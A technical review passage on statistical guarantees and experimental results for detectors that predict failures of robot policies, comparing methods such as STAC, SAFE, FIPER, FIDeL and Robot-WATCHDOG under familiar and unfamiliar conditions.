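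In one experiment, a drone had to avoid obstacles, and a predictor had to warn of a crash at least half a second ahead, the time the drone needs to stop. After training on 20,000 simulated environments, the upper bound on the predictor's error rate was 12.8%, and its error rate in further simulations was 10.1%. When the researchers placed extra obstacles behind others, where the drone could not see them, the bound was 15.4% and the error rate was 12.5%. In 30 real flights across the two settings, the predictor caught all 11 that would have ended in a crash and raised 3 false alarms in the other 19.

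They also tested three versions of the policy on a robot arm picking up mugs. For one version, the predictor was wrong in 4 of 30 real trials (13.3%), just above its bound of 13.0%. Thirty trials are too few to show that the bound failed, but the researchers point out that real camera images differ from simulated ones, which would violate the guarantee's premise.

Farid and colleagues need thousands of runs for high confidence because they train a large network and bound its error with the same data. If the score is already fixed, designers can set the threshold at the lowest of 59 failure scores and be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) is about guarantees of this kind. In the example with N(3,1) failures, this lower threshold raises the average false alarm rate to about 26%.

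Both approaches become impractical as policies improve. If a policy fails once in 1,000 runs, it takes about 19,000 runs on average to collect 19 failures. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that rare failures limit their method and statistical approaches in general.

### Failures in the score and in the threshold

Designers can use failures to train the score, set the threshold, or both. They can bound misses only by using failures to set the threshold or to test it afterwards.

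*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that uses failures only for the score. A small neural network computes the score from the internal activity of a vision-language-action model and is trained on successes and failures from several tasks. The threshold is a band like that of Xu and colleagues, calibrated on successful runs, so the formal guarantee covers only false alarms. *FailureSpot* also uses failures only for its score.

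Training on failures improved the score. On simulated tasks not seen in training, the better version of *SAFE* had an average AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.65 for STAC. The comparison is a little unfair to STAC, which drew only 10 samples at each step instead of the 256 its designers used for some tasks, and could not run on one of the policies. On a real robot, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, no detector in the comparison had an AUC above 0.64 on unseen tasks. The paper attributes this to the greater variety of the real tasks, which meant their failures had less in common.

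A detector trained on labelled failures can also learn the wrong thing. In one simulator, successful runs stop when the task is done, while failed runs continue to the time limit, so a detector could separate them perfectly by elapsed time alone. To prevent this, the *SAFE* comparison evaluates every run of a task only up to the length of the shortest one.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (November 2026) makes the most complete use of labels. Its detector learns from failures, and a method called Learn-then-Test then chooses the threshold using separate successes and failures. The method tests candidate thresholds against one limit on false alarms and another on missed failures, and keeps only those for which the data support both, so that both limits hold together with a chosen level of confidence. People marked the moment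 each failure became obvious, and an alarm after that moment, such as one raised after the robot has dropped a glass, does not count as a detection.

Both limits held in every trial where the method certified a threshold, but on unseen tasks the limit on false alarms held in only 40% to 86% of certified trials. That was much better than the 0% to 21% for other detectors, but it is no longer a guarantee. *SAFE* also raised more false alarms on unseen tasks than its target allowed in three of five benchmarks. Labelled failures from old tasks gave neither detector information about what success would look like on new ones.

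### Kinds of failure

The miss rate is an average over failures, so a bound on it can hold even if the monitor never catches one kind of failure. Suppose 5% of the failures in the nut-and-peg task are nuts that come to rest at a tilt. A monitor that misses all of these and catches every other failure has a miss rate of 5%.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, study the same problem using predictions for medical patients. Prediction intervals with 95% coverage on average could be wrong for every patient under 25, provided they are right often enough for everyone else. When patients' characteristics vary continuously, any method that guarantees 95% coverage for each individual patient without assumptions produces intervals of infinite expected length.

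A weaker guarantee covers every group above a certain size. If a group makes up a share s of all failures, its miss rate can be at most β/s, since otherwise the overall rate would exceed β. Calibrating to an overall miss rate of 0.5% therefore ensures at most 5% misses in every group that makes up at least a tenth of failures. This takes at least 199 failures, and the false alarm rate is about 34% if failure scores follow N(3,1). For prediction intervals, Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do meaningfully better if the groups can be arbitrary.

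A designer can avoid this problem by naming the groups in advance. The designer could collect 19 failures of each known kind and use the lowest score among all of them as the threshold. The miss rate would then be at most 5% for each kind on the list. If the monitor can identify which group a run belongs to, it can use a different threshold for each group. Luo and colleagues suggest a driver alert that keeps its guarantee whether or not it is raining, but leave this to future work.

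The mix of failure types matters more than the ratio of failures to successes. Luo and colleagues' threshold depends only on the failures, so a laboratory can provoke as many as it likes without weakening the bound. When they deleted safe situations from the calibration data, the results hardly changed. But if the laboratory provokes mostly dropped nuts and the robot in use mostly leaves them tilted, the laboratory failures are no longer exchangeable with those in use, and the bound no longer applies. Nor does it apply to a failure involving an object nobody has tried. The bounded-shift formulas also work for failures, but they still require a limit on how much the failures have changed.

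Labels for both outcomes can also show how often a group of runs fails, which was the quantity missing from the green towel example. Sammut (2025), in *Towards Failure Detection With Statistical Guarantees*, a workshop talk on image classifiers, explains that labelled data can't determine the error probability of a single new input without further assumptions. But with n labelled examples from a group, the group's true error rate lies within √(ln(2/a)/(2n)) of the observed rate with probability at least 1 − a. The diffusion policy failed in 24 of 50 runs with the green towel, so with 95% confidence its failure rate there is between 29% and 67%, whereas before those runs it could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

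The same 50 runs could also have served for calibration. With green towels, the 26 successes are enough to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%, and the 24 failures are enough to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, but neither guarantee extends to blue towels. Each guarantee also has its own threshold, and one monitor can meet both only if the scores of successes and failures are far enough apart.

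### Labels that arrive during use

Instead of testing each new condition beforehand, the designers can let the monitor adjust as it learns how runs turned out. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this for prediction intervals. Applied to false alarms, their method replaces the fixed level δ with a level δ_t that changes after every successful run:

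δ_{t+1} = δ_t + κ(δ − e_t)

Here e_t is 1 if the monitor raised a false alarm and 0 if it did not, and κ is a small step size. A false alarm lowers δ_t, which raises the threshold for the next run. A success without an alarm lowers the threshold slightly.

The long-run false alarm rate then approaches δ whatever the robot meets. The proof takes three steps:

1. If δ_t falls below 0, the threshold becomes infinite, so there are no more false alarms and δ_t rises again. If it goes above 1, the monitor always raises an alarm and δ_t falls. It therefore stays between −κ and 1 + κ.
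2. Adding up the changes over T successful runs gives δ_{T+1} − δ₁ = κ(Tδ − number of false alarms).
3. The left side is limited in size by step 1, so dividing by κT shows that the observed false alarm rate differs from δ by at most (max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + κ)/(κT).

The proof uses only the feedback. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (Sun, 2022) contrasts this with ordinary conformal prediction, which assumes exchangeable data but gives its guarantee for the next case.

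With δ = 0.05 and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès use, the bound comes within 5 percentage points of the target only after 3,820 successful runs. A step size of 0.05 reduces this to 400 but makes the monitor erratic. At that step size, one false alarm lowers δ_t from 0.05 to 0.0025. With 50 calibration runs, this makes the threshold infinite, so the monitor can't catch any failure until seven more runs have succeeded.

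Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility, with a target coverage of 90%. For Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, the coverage of intervals with a fixed level fell far below the target during the 2008 financial crisis, while that of the adaptive intervals stayed close to it. The method suits stock prices well because the true value becomes known every day without anyone having to label it.

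A robot's outcomes are harder to obtain. If an alarm stops the robot, nobody learns whether the run would have succeeded, and so whether the alarm was false. Farid and colleagues repeated each stopped flight without the predictor to see whether the drone crashed. That is acceptable in a laboratory, but in use it would allow the crashes the monitor is meant to prevent. To control misses instead of false alarms, the designers would update the level after each failure, and the bound would depend on the number of failures instead of successes. With a step size of 0.05, the robot would have to fail 400 times before the bound narrowed to 5 percentage points.

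The guarantee also covers only the average false alarm rate over time. If one successful run in 20 involves a green towel, a monitor that stops all of these runs and no others has a false alarm rate of 5%. A monitor that ignores the robot and raises an alarm in every twentieth run has the same rate. The method places no limit on false alarms under any particular R, so it doesn't contradict the earlier proof that a limit for every R rules out useful detection.

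### What the "or" should mean

Agia and colleagues wrote that the guarantees are impossible without assumptions about out-of-distribution scenarios or without failure data. Whether either is enough depends on the kind of run. Each data-based bound in the table assumes that the next run of that kind is exchangeable with the ones collected.

| Kind of run | Error to limit | Data that give a bound | Assumption that can replace those data |
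|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar success | False alarm | Successes from familiar conditions | None needed, since these are the usual calibration runs |
| Familiar failure | Miss | Failures from familiar conditions | Most failures score above a known value, or failures are nowhere too concentrated |
| OOD success | False alarm | Successes from the same new conditions | Successes, or their scores, change by at most a known amount |
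| OOD failure | Miss | Failures from the same new conditions | As for familiar failures, but holding in the new conditions too. With familiar failures in hand, a limit on how far failures shift is enough |

For the detection half, "or" is correct in the ordinary sense. Either failure data or an assumption about how failures score is enough by itself, though the assumption has to cover familiar failures too. Failures alone are enough to limit misses, and successes are needed only to measure how many false alarms this causes. The other statement by Agia and colleagues, that a detection guarantee needs both successful and unsuccessful runs, is therefore too strong.

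Even with failure data, guaranteeing a limit on false alarms requires either an assumption about R or successes from R. Suppose the designers know Q exactly and their monitor catches 95% of failures. Successes in some new condition might produce the same recordings as those failures up to the moment of the alarm, for instance because the robot fumbles in the same way and then recovers. The monitor would stop 95% of these successes too. A higher guaranteed detection rate therefore raises the worst-case false-alarm rate on OOD successes.

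## What experiments find under unfamiliar conditions

A failure detector calibrated only on successful runs may still work in unfamiliar conditions, but its performance isn't guaranteed. Researchers have tested many of these detectors on robots that face unfamiliar objects, positions and camera views. Some caught nearly every failure and flagged almost none of the successful runs. Others, whose thresholds were set the same way, flagged every run or missed most failures.

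### Same calibration, different false alarm rates

The clearest test is the box-closing task, in which Agia and colleagues scaled the box unevenly, beyond the range in the training demonstrations, and compared STAC with nine other scores. They added up each score over the run and set its threshold at the 95th percentile of the totals from 50 successful runs under familiar conditions. The table gives the results for six of the detectors, averaged over three random seeds.

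| Score | Familiar successes flagged | OOD successes flagged | OOD failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance, policy's own network | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Embedding distance, general image network | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance to the closest new plan | 3% | 73% | 100% |
| STAC | 6% | 7% | 99% |
| Denoising loss | 10% | 6% | 100% |
| Variance of planned actions | 6% | 0% | 28% |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent an image or other observation. The first two scores measure how far the current embedding is from those in the calibration runs. The third compares the robot's last plan with the closest of a batch of newly drawn plans. The denoising loss measures how poorly the policy removes noise that the researchers add to its own planned actions. The STAC row is for the version that uses maximum mean discrepancy, one of three measures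 the researchers tried for the distance between two collections of plans.

All six detectors flagged 2% to 10% of familiar successes, roughly as intended. Their false alarm rates on unfamiliar successes ranged from 0% to 100%, and the rates on familiar successes did not predict how the detectors would rank. The detector with the lowest false alarm rate on familiar boxes flagged every success with an unfamiliar one, while the detector with the highest rate on familiar boxes had a slightly lower rate on unfamiliar ones. Detection rates varied almost as much, from 28% to 100%.

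The embedding detectors responded to the box rather than to what the robot did with it. In failed runs with an unfamiliar box, the version based on the policy's own network raised its alarm after 1.6 seconds on average, when the robot had hardly begun and more than 22 seconds of the run remained.

Combined figures can hide false alarms on unfamiliar boxes. Across familiar and unfamiliar boxes together, the detector based on the general image network caught every failure, flagged 32% of successes and classified 79% of runs correctly. This detector would stop the robot every time someone brought a new kind of box, but the combined figures could make it look decent and only a little too cautious.

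The same kind of detector did well in PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. According to Agia and colleagues, unfamiliar observations happened to coincide with failure in that task. The denoising loss did as well as STAC on boxes, but only STAC had a balanced accuracy above 90% in PushT. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, so random guessing and a constant alarm both score 50%.

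### Steady failures and a second monitor

STAC's good result with boxes did not carry over to other shifts, even within the same task. Agia and colleagues also tested it on unfamiliar boxes that mostly caused steady failures, in which the policy's successive plans agreed with one another. In the cloth task, they moved the object outside the area it had occupied in the demonstrations. They then added the vision-language model as a second monitor and raised an alarm if either monitor did.

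| Test | Failures caught, STAC alone | Failures caught, both monitors | Successes flagged, STAC alone | Successes flagged, both monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, first set of unfamiliar sizes | 99% | 100% | 7% | 10% |
| Box, second set of unfamiliar sizes | 61% | 96% | no successes | no successes |
| Cloth, unfamiliar positions | 9% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloth, familiar positions | 100% | 100% | 7% | 12% |
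| Chair, real robot | 80% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

STAC's detection rate ranged from 9% to 99% in unfamiliar conditions, although its false alarm rate in familiar conditions hardly changed. Adding the vision-language model made little difference to detection when the policy behaved erratically as it failed, but a very large difference when it behaved steadily. It also caused a few extra false alarms in most of the tests that had enough successful runs to measure them.

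The 0% false-alarm rate in the cloth task is weak evidence because it probably rests on a single run. The policy succeeded in only 3% of runs with unfamiliar positions, and the published percentages all fit a test with 33 failures and one success. A monitor that flagged half of all OOD successes would have an even chance of not flagging that one run. The 100% detection rate for familiar positions probably also rests on a single run, since the percentages there fit 43 successes and one failure.

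The choice of model also mattered. The results with both monitors use the better model for each task, GPT-4o for the box and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the cloth. In the cloth task, the researchers also gave Claude three versions of the instructions, one with a video of a successful run and another with pictures of the finished task, and took a majority vote. Voting raised Claude's own detection rate from 79% to 85% and cut its false alarm rate from 16% to 7%. A designer with a new task would need labelled runs, including failures, to find out which model to use and whether voting was worthwhile.

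### Alarms that come late

The vision-language model often raises its alarm near the end of a task. Used alone under unfamiliar conditions, GPT-4o raised alarms after 21 to 22 seconds on average in the 24-second box task, and Claude after 12 seconds in the 13-second cloth task. By then, the outcome is often visible in the video. Such late alarms are adequate for failures that do no harm while they develop, which is what Agia and colleagues used the model to detect, but they come too late to prevent a collision.

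STAC is faster, but its running total also benefits from the length of failed runs. Römer and colleagues found that running totals detect failures much better on tasks where failed runs last far longer than successful ones, and concluded that the extra length accounts for most of the detections.

They also tried STAC on the PushT runs that Agia and colleagues published, but added up only the most recent distances. STAC then caught 49% of failures, compared with the 95% that Agia and colleagues reported with a running total. The two tests also set their thresholds slightly differently, but the shorter window is probably the main reason for the gap.

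Xu and colleagues found the same problem when they used STAC in simulation. In a task where the robot places a square nut on a peg, successful runs took 151 steps on average under familiar conditions, but STAC raised its alarms after 352 steps. In nearly all their settings, STAC raised its alarm only after a typical successful run would have finished.

At that point, a simple timer would do just as well, as in one of the simulators used to test *SAFE*. This is consistent with the proofs about detection, because the designers are using their knowledge that failures last longer. But under R, the timer sounds a false alarm if the robot takes longer to fold a crumpled towel and still succeeds.

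### Thresholds from familiar runs and from the new setting

Xu and colleagues ran the largest tests in simulation, using four tasks: placing a nut, passing a hammer from one arm to the other, moving a can between bins and assembling a frame. To create unfamiliar conditions, they raised the camera 10 centimetres partway through each run, as if someone had bumped it. They tested their faster policy on each task in 1,000 familiar runs and 2,000 runs with the bump. The bump lowered the success rate from 85% to 63% on the hammer task and from 77% to 53% on the frame task.

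The best candidate score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and about 74% on real robots. At 76%, the miss rate and the false alarm rate add up to 48%, for instance 24% each. That is clearly better than guessing, but the best score in each setting was picked after the results were known, and designers of a new system would have to choose one beforehand. Xu and colleagues' own score came first in just over half of the 16 comparisons in simulation, and STAC came first in four.

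Their other summary measure, weighted accuracy, needs careful interpretation. It multiplies the detection rate by the share of runs that succeed, multiplies the share of successful runs that trigger no alarm by the share of runs that fail, and adds the two results. If 90% of runs succeed, a detector that always raises an alarm scores 90%. Ordinary accuracy swaps the weights and would give the same detector 10%.

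With the bumped camera, thresholds set on familiar runs still worked well. On real robots, with the crumpled towel and the green one, most detectors did worse, and some flagged nearly all successful runs as failures. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the policies, which coped less well with the new towels than with the bump. Even the successful runs with these towels were often slow or jerky, and their detector scores were higher than those of familiar successes.

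Xu and colleagues therefore also set thresholds using successful runs from the new setting. For the crumpled towel, they calibrated on 17 of the 29 successful runs and tested on 20 runs, of which 12 succeeded and 8 failed. They report that thresholds made for each setting improved performance on the real robots. By the rank argument, false alarms should fall because the calibration runs and the new successes now come from the same R, so the threshold rises to allow for the new successes' higher scores. But the detector then misses any failure that scores between the old threshold and the new one.

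These calibration sets were very small. The threshold for the crumpled towel was a band, and only 13 of the 17 runs counted towards the minimum number needed for the guarantee. The lowest false alarm rate that 13 runs can guarantee is 1/14, or 7.1%, which is above the 5% target. The test sets were small too. For the green towel and the faster policy, the test with new thresholds had 20 runs and only two failed, so its detection rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

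Xu and colleagues raise the option of counting the slow and jerky successes as failures. This would lower the policy's measured success rate as well as the detector's false alarm rate. Suppose a detector flags 20 of the 29 successes with the crumpled towel, and all 20 are jerky. Relabeling them as failures would cut the false alarm rate from 69% to zero, but it would also cut the success rate from 58% to 18%, even though the policy has not changed.

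A designer also can't consistently use the same slow and jerky runs for both relabelling and recalibration. Calibration on successes from the new setting treats these runs as normal and raises the threshold to let them pass, while relabelling treats them as failures that the monitor was right to catch.

### Requiring two alarms

FIPER, the detector of Römer and colleagues, is designed to avoid flagging OOD successes by raising an alarm only when observations are unfamiliar and the policy is uncertain. It should therefore raise no alarm when a policy recognises a green towel as a towel and picks it up with low uncertainty.

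For the first condition, a neural network is trained to copy the output of a second network whose weights are random and fixed. The score is the size of the copying error, which is small for familiar observations and usually large for others because the first network is trained only on observations from successful runs.

For the second condition, FIPER draws a batch of plans from the policy and divides the space around the robot's hand into small cells. For each future moment, it computes the entropy of the planned positions, which measures how widely they spread over the cells. The entropy is low when the policy is choosing between two good routes, even if they are far apart, because the positions fall into a few cells, and it is high when the policy has no clear plan and the positions scatter over many. FIPER adds up both scores over recent moments, so a single odd image is less likely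 to trigger an alarm.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. They compared it with a version that raised an alarm if either score was too high, and tested each version with three kinds of threshold.

| Threshold | Failures caught, both scores required | Successes flagged, both scores required | Failures caught, either score enough | Successes flagged, either score enough |
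|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band | 72% | 16% | 98% | 82% |
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 93% | 57% |
| Simple time-varying | 91% | 35% | 100% | 95% |

Requiring both alarms lowered the false alarm rate by 44 to 66 percentage points, but it also lowered the detection rate by 9 to 34 points. This trade-off was very good with the simple time-varying threshold. The version that required only one alarm caught every failure because it flagged almost every run.

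FIPER relies on failures being both unfamiliar and hesitant. When failures are steady, as in the cloth task, the hesitation condition could cancel a correct alarm from the unfamiliarity condition. FIPER's tests did not include that task.

Another detector in the comparison measured how far an observation was from clusters of familiar ones. It caught 99% of failures but also flagged 76% of successes, and in the chair task it flagged every success. Agia and colleagues found similar results for embedding distance with boxes.

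FIPER's overall false alarm rate of 35% is an average over tasks whose rates ranged from 7% for the chair to 56% for PushT. It also combines familiar and unfamiliar successes. In a task where the robot sorts blocks into boxes, 100 test runs were familiar and 300 had new block sizes or box positions. At the reported success rates, 89 of the familiar runs and 171 of the unfamiliar ones succeeded. FIPER flagged 43% of these successes, or about 112 runs. If it flagged 5.5% of the familiar successes, the average of the target levels, it would have flagged about 63% of the unfamiliar ones. But this threshold has no guarantee even under familiar conditions, so FIPER may have flagged more of the familiar successes, and the true figure for unfamiliar ones could be much lower. The combined rate isn't enough to calculate it.

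Römer and colleagues compared average scores for the four kinds of run. As they had hoped, both of FIPER's scores were clearly higher for familiar failures than for OOD successes. But a gap between averages is not enough for a good detector. The cluster-based detector had a larger gap between failures and successes but still flagged most successes because the scores of individual runs overlapped.

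One of the real tasks resembles the thought experiment about a towel with an invisible coating. The robot had to fold a rope into a pretzel shape. In some runs, the researchers first twisted the rope around its own axis, which changes how it bends. The first camera images looked normal, and the difference appeared only after the robot laid down one end and the rope sprang back. The twist caused two of the ten failures. FIPER caught all ten but also wrongly flagged 30% of the successful runs. No detector could have warned about the twist from the first image.

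### Filtering out harmless anomalies

A vision-language model can also cancel alarms instead of adding them. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, use one this way in a detector called FIDeL. It works in three steps:

1. FIDeL stores the average appearance and normal variation of each part of the image at each stage of the expert demonstrations. It matches every new image to the most similar stage, so a robot that works slowly but correctly should not look unusual.
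2. It flags the image if enough parts of it exceed a threshold calibrated on other demonstrations. The designer decides how many parts are enough.
3. A vision-language model receives a description of the task, the matching image from a demonstration, the new image and a map of the suspicious areas. It decides whether the anomaly is harmless or a failure.

The researchers made a dataset, BotFails, with ten household and industrial tasks, such as setting a table and sorting screws. Its anomalies include harmless events, such as a person walking past in the background, and failures, such as a spilled cup.

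Before filtering, the detector distinguished anomalies from normal images on BotFails with an AUC of 70.5%, compared with 65.2% for the score of Xu and colleagues. On a separate soldering task, the figures were 86.7% and 82.6%. These results cover anomalies of any kind, so they don't measure how well either score separates failures from harmless changes. Rolland and colleagues report that the complete system improved failure detection accuracy on BotFails by 17.38% over existing methods.

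In one soldering run shown in detail, the filter removed false alarms but also introduced a few misses by cancelling correct alarms. The filter can only cancel alarms raised by the first two steps, so it can't catch failures that those steps missed. It also can't increase the false alarm rate, so any limit on false alarms that holds before filtering still holds afterwards.

Much of the benefit under unfamiliar conditions comes from the task description and the model's general knowledge rather than the successful runs. The model can use these to judge that a passer-by doesn't matter and a spilled cup does. Calibration doesn't measure how often these judgements are right, particularly for objects and tasks the model knows less well.

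FIDeL also sets its thresholds from expert demonstrations, a choice that caused false alarms with STAC. FIDeL may produce fewer false alarms because it matches images to stages, so a difference in speed no longer counts as an anomaly, but the policy may differ from the expert in other ways.

### Tracking objects instead of images

A designer can choose a score that harmless changes don't affect, instead of filtering out the alarms they cause. In *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret reduce each video to the paths of labelled objects and the robot's hand. A person in the background or a change in lighting then has no effect, as long as the tracking program can still follow the objects.

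The simpler of the two scores measures how far each object strays from the nearest path it took in a demonstration. It adds a penalty if objects that normally move together stop doing so, or if normally separate objects start moving together. The other score comes from a neural network that predicts where the objects will go next. Both should detect when the robot picks up the wrong item or puts things down in the wrong place, even if every movement looks normal.

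Rolland and colleagues tested both scores on four BotFails tasks and on two new ones, setting a table and sorting waste on a moving conveyor belt. They repeated the tests with ten different splits of the demonstrations. They report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the alarms match the failures perfectly and 0 if they are no better than chance.

| Detector | BotFails, best threshold | BotFails, calibrated threshold | New tasks, best threshold | New tasks, calibrated threshold |
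|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler object score | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Best detector from earlier work | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The best threshold gives the highest coefficient on the test data, so finding it requires labelled failures. The calibrated threshold uses only successful demonstrations. For the simpler object score, the lack of failure data lowered the coefficient by 0.07 on BotFails and 0.08 on the new tasks. These modest losses suggest that the choice of score mattered far more than the exact threshold in these tests. The neural network did better than the simpler score only on the conveyor belt.

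The choice of tasks favoured the method. The researchers left out six of the ten BotFails tasks, including those with liquids or objects that change shape, because the method needs solid objects that it can tell apart. They designed the new tasks to test for mistakes in how objects relate to one another, which is what their scores measure. FIDeL, one of the earlier detectors in the comparison, was built to cover all ten BotFails tasks.

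An object's path also leaves out information that other scores would use. *Robot-WATCHDOG* records where each object is and how fast it moves, but not whether it is upright. A nut resting on the peg at a slight tilt would be in almost the same position as a flat one, so the score could easily miss the tilt. A towel too smooth to absorb liquid could follow exactly the same path as one that works.

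### How far a good result reaches

An experiment measures a detector's performance only under the shifts tested. A success-only detector can therefore do well with unfamiliar boxes without contradicting the proofs that no such detector can be good under every shift. STAC, for example, caught 99% of failures with one set of unfamiliar boxes and 61% with another, and nothing in its calibration runs distinguished the two sets.

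The choice of sensors also affects which shifts a test includes. Agia and colleagues gave their policies the shapes and positions of objects as clouds of points instead of ordinary images, partly to make the policies more sensitive to small changes in size and position. Detectors that use the policy's own view of the scene therefore had a good chance of detecting those changes too. An input of only points contains no colour, so a green towel would look the same as a white one of the same shape.

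The results can support a valid bound for the shift that was tested, because the test runs are labelled data from the new R and Q. In the chair test, the combined monitors caught all 10 failures and flagged one of 10 successes. If later runs come from the same distributions, we can be 95% confident that the detection rate is at least 74% and, separately, 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 39%. These bounds are much weaker than the observed rates of 100% and 10%, but they require no assumption about the scores. They don't apply to a different chair or floor.

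Test failures can also influence a detector calibrated only on successful runs. Römer and colleagues computed FIPER's thresholds from successes alone, but they chose the type of threshold, a simple time-varying one, and how many recent moments to add up by what worked best across all their test environments, including on failed runs. They did the same for the detectors they compared it with, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the results for all of them are probably somewhat better than a designer would get on a new task.
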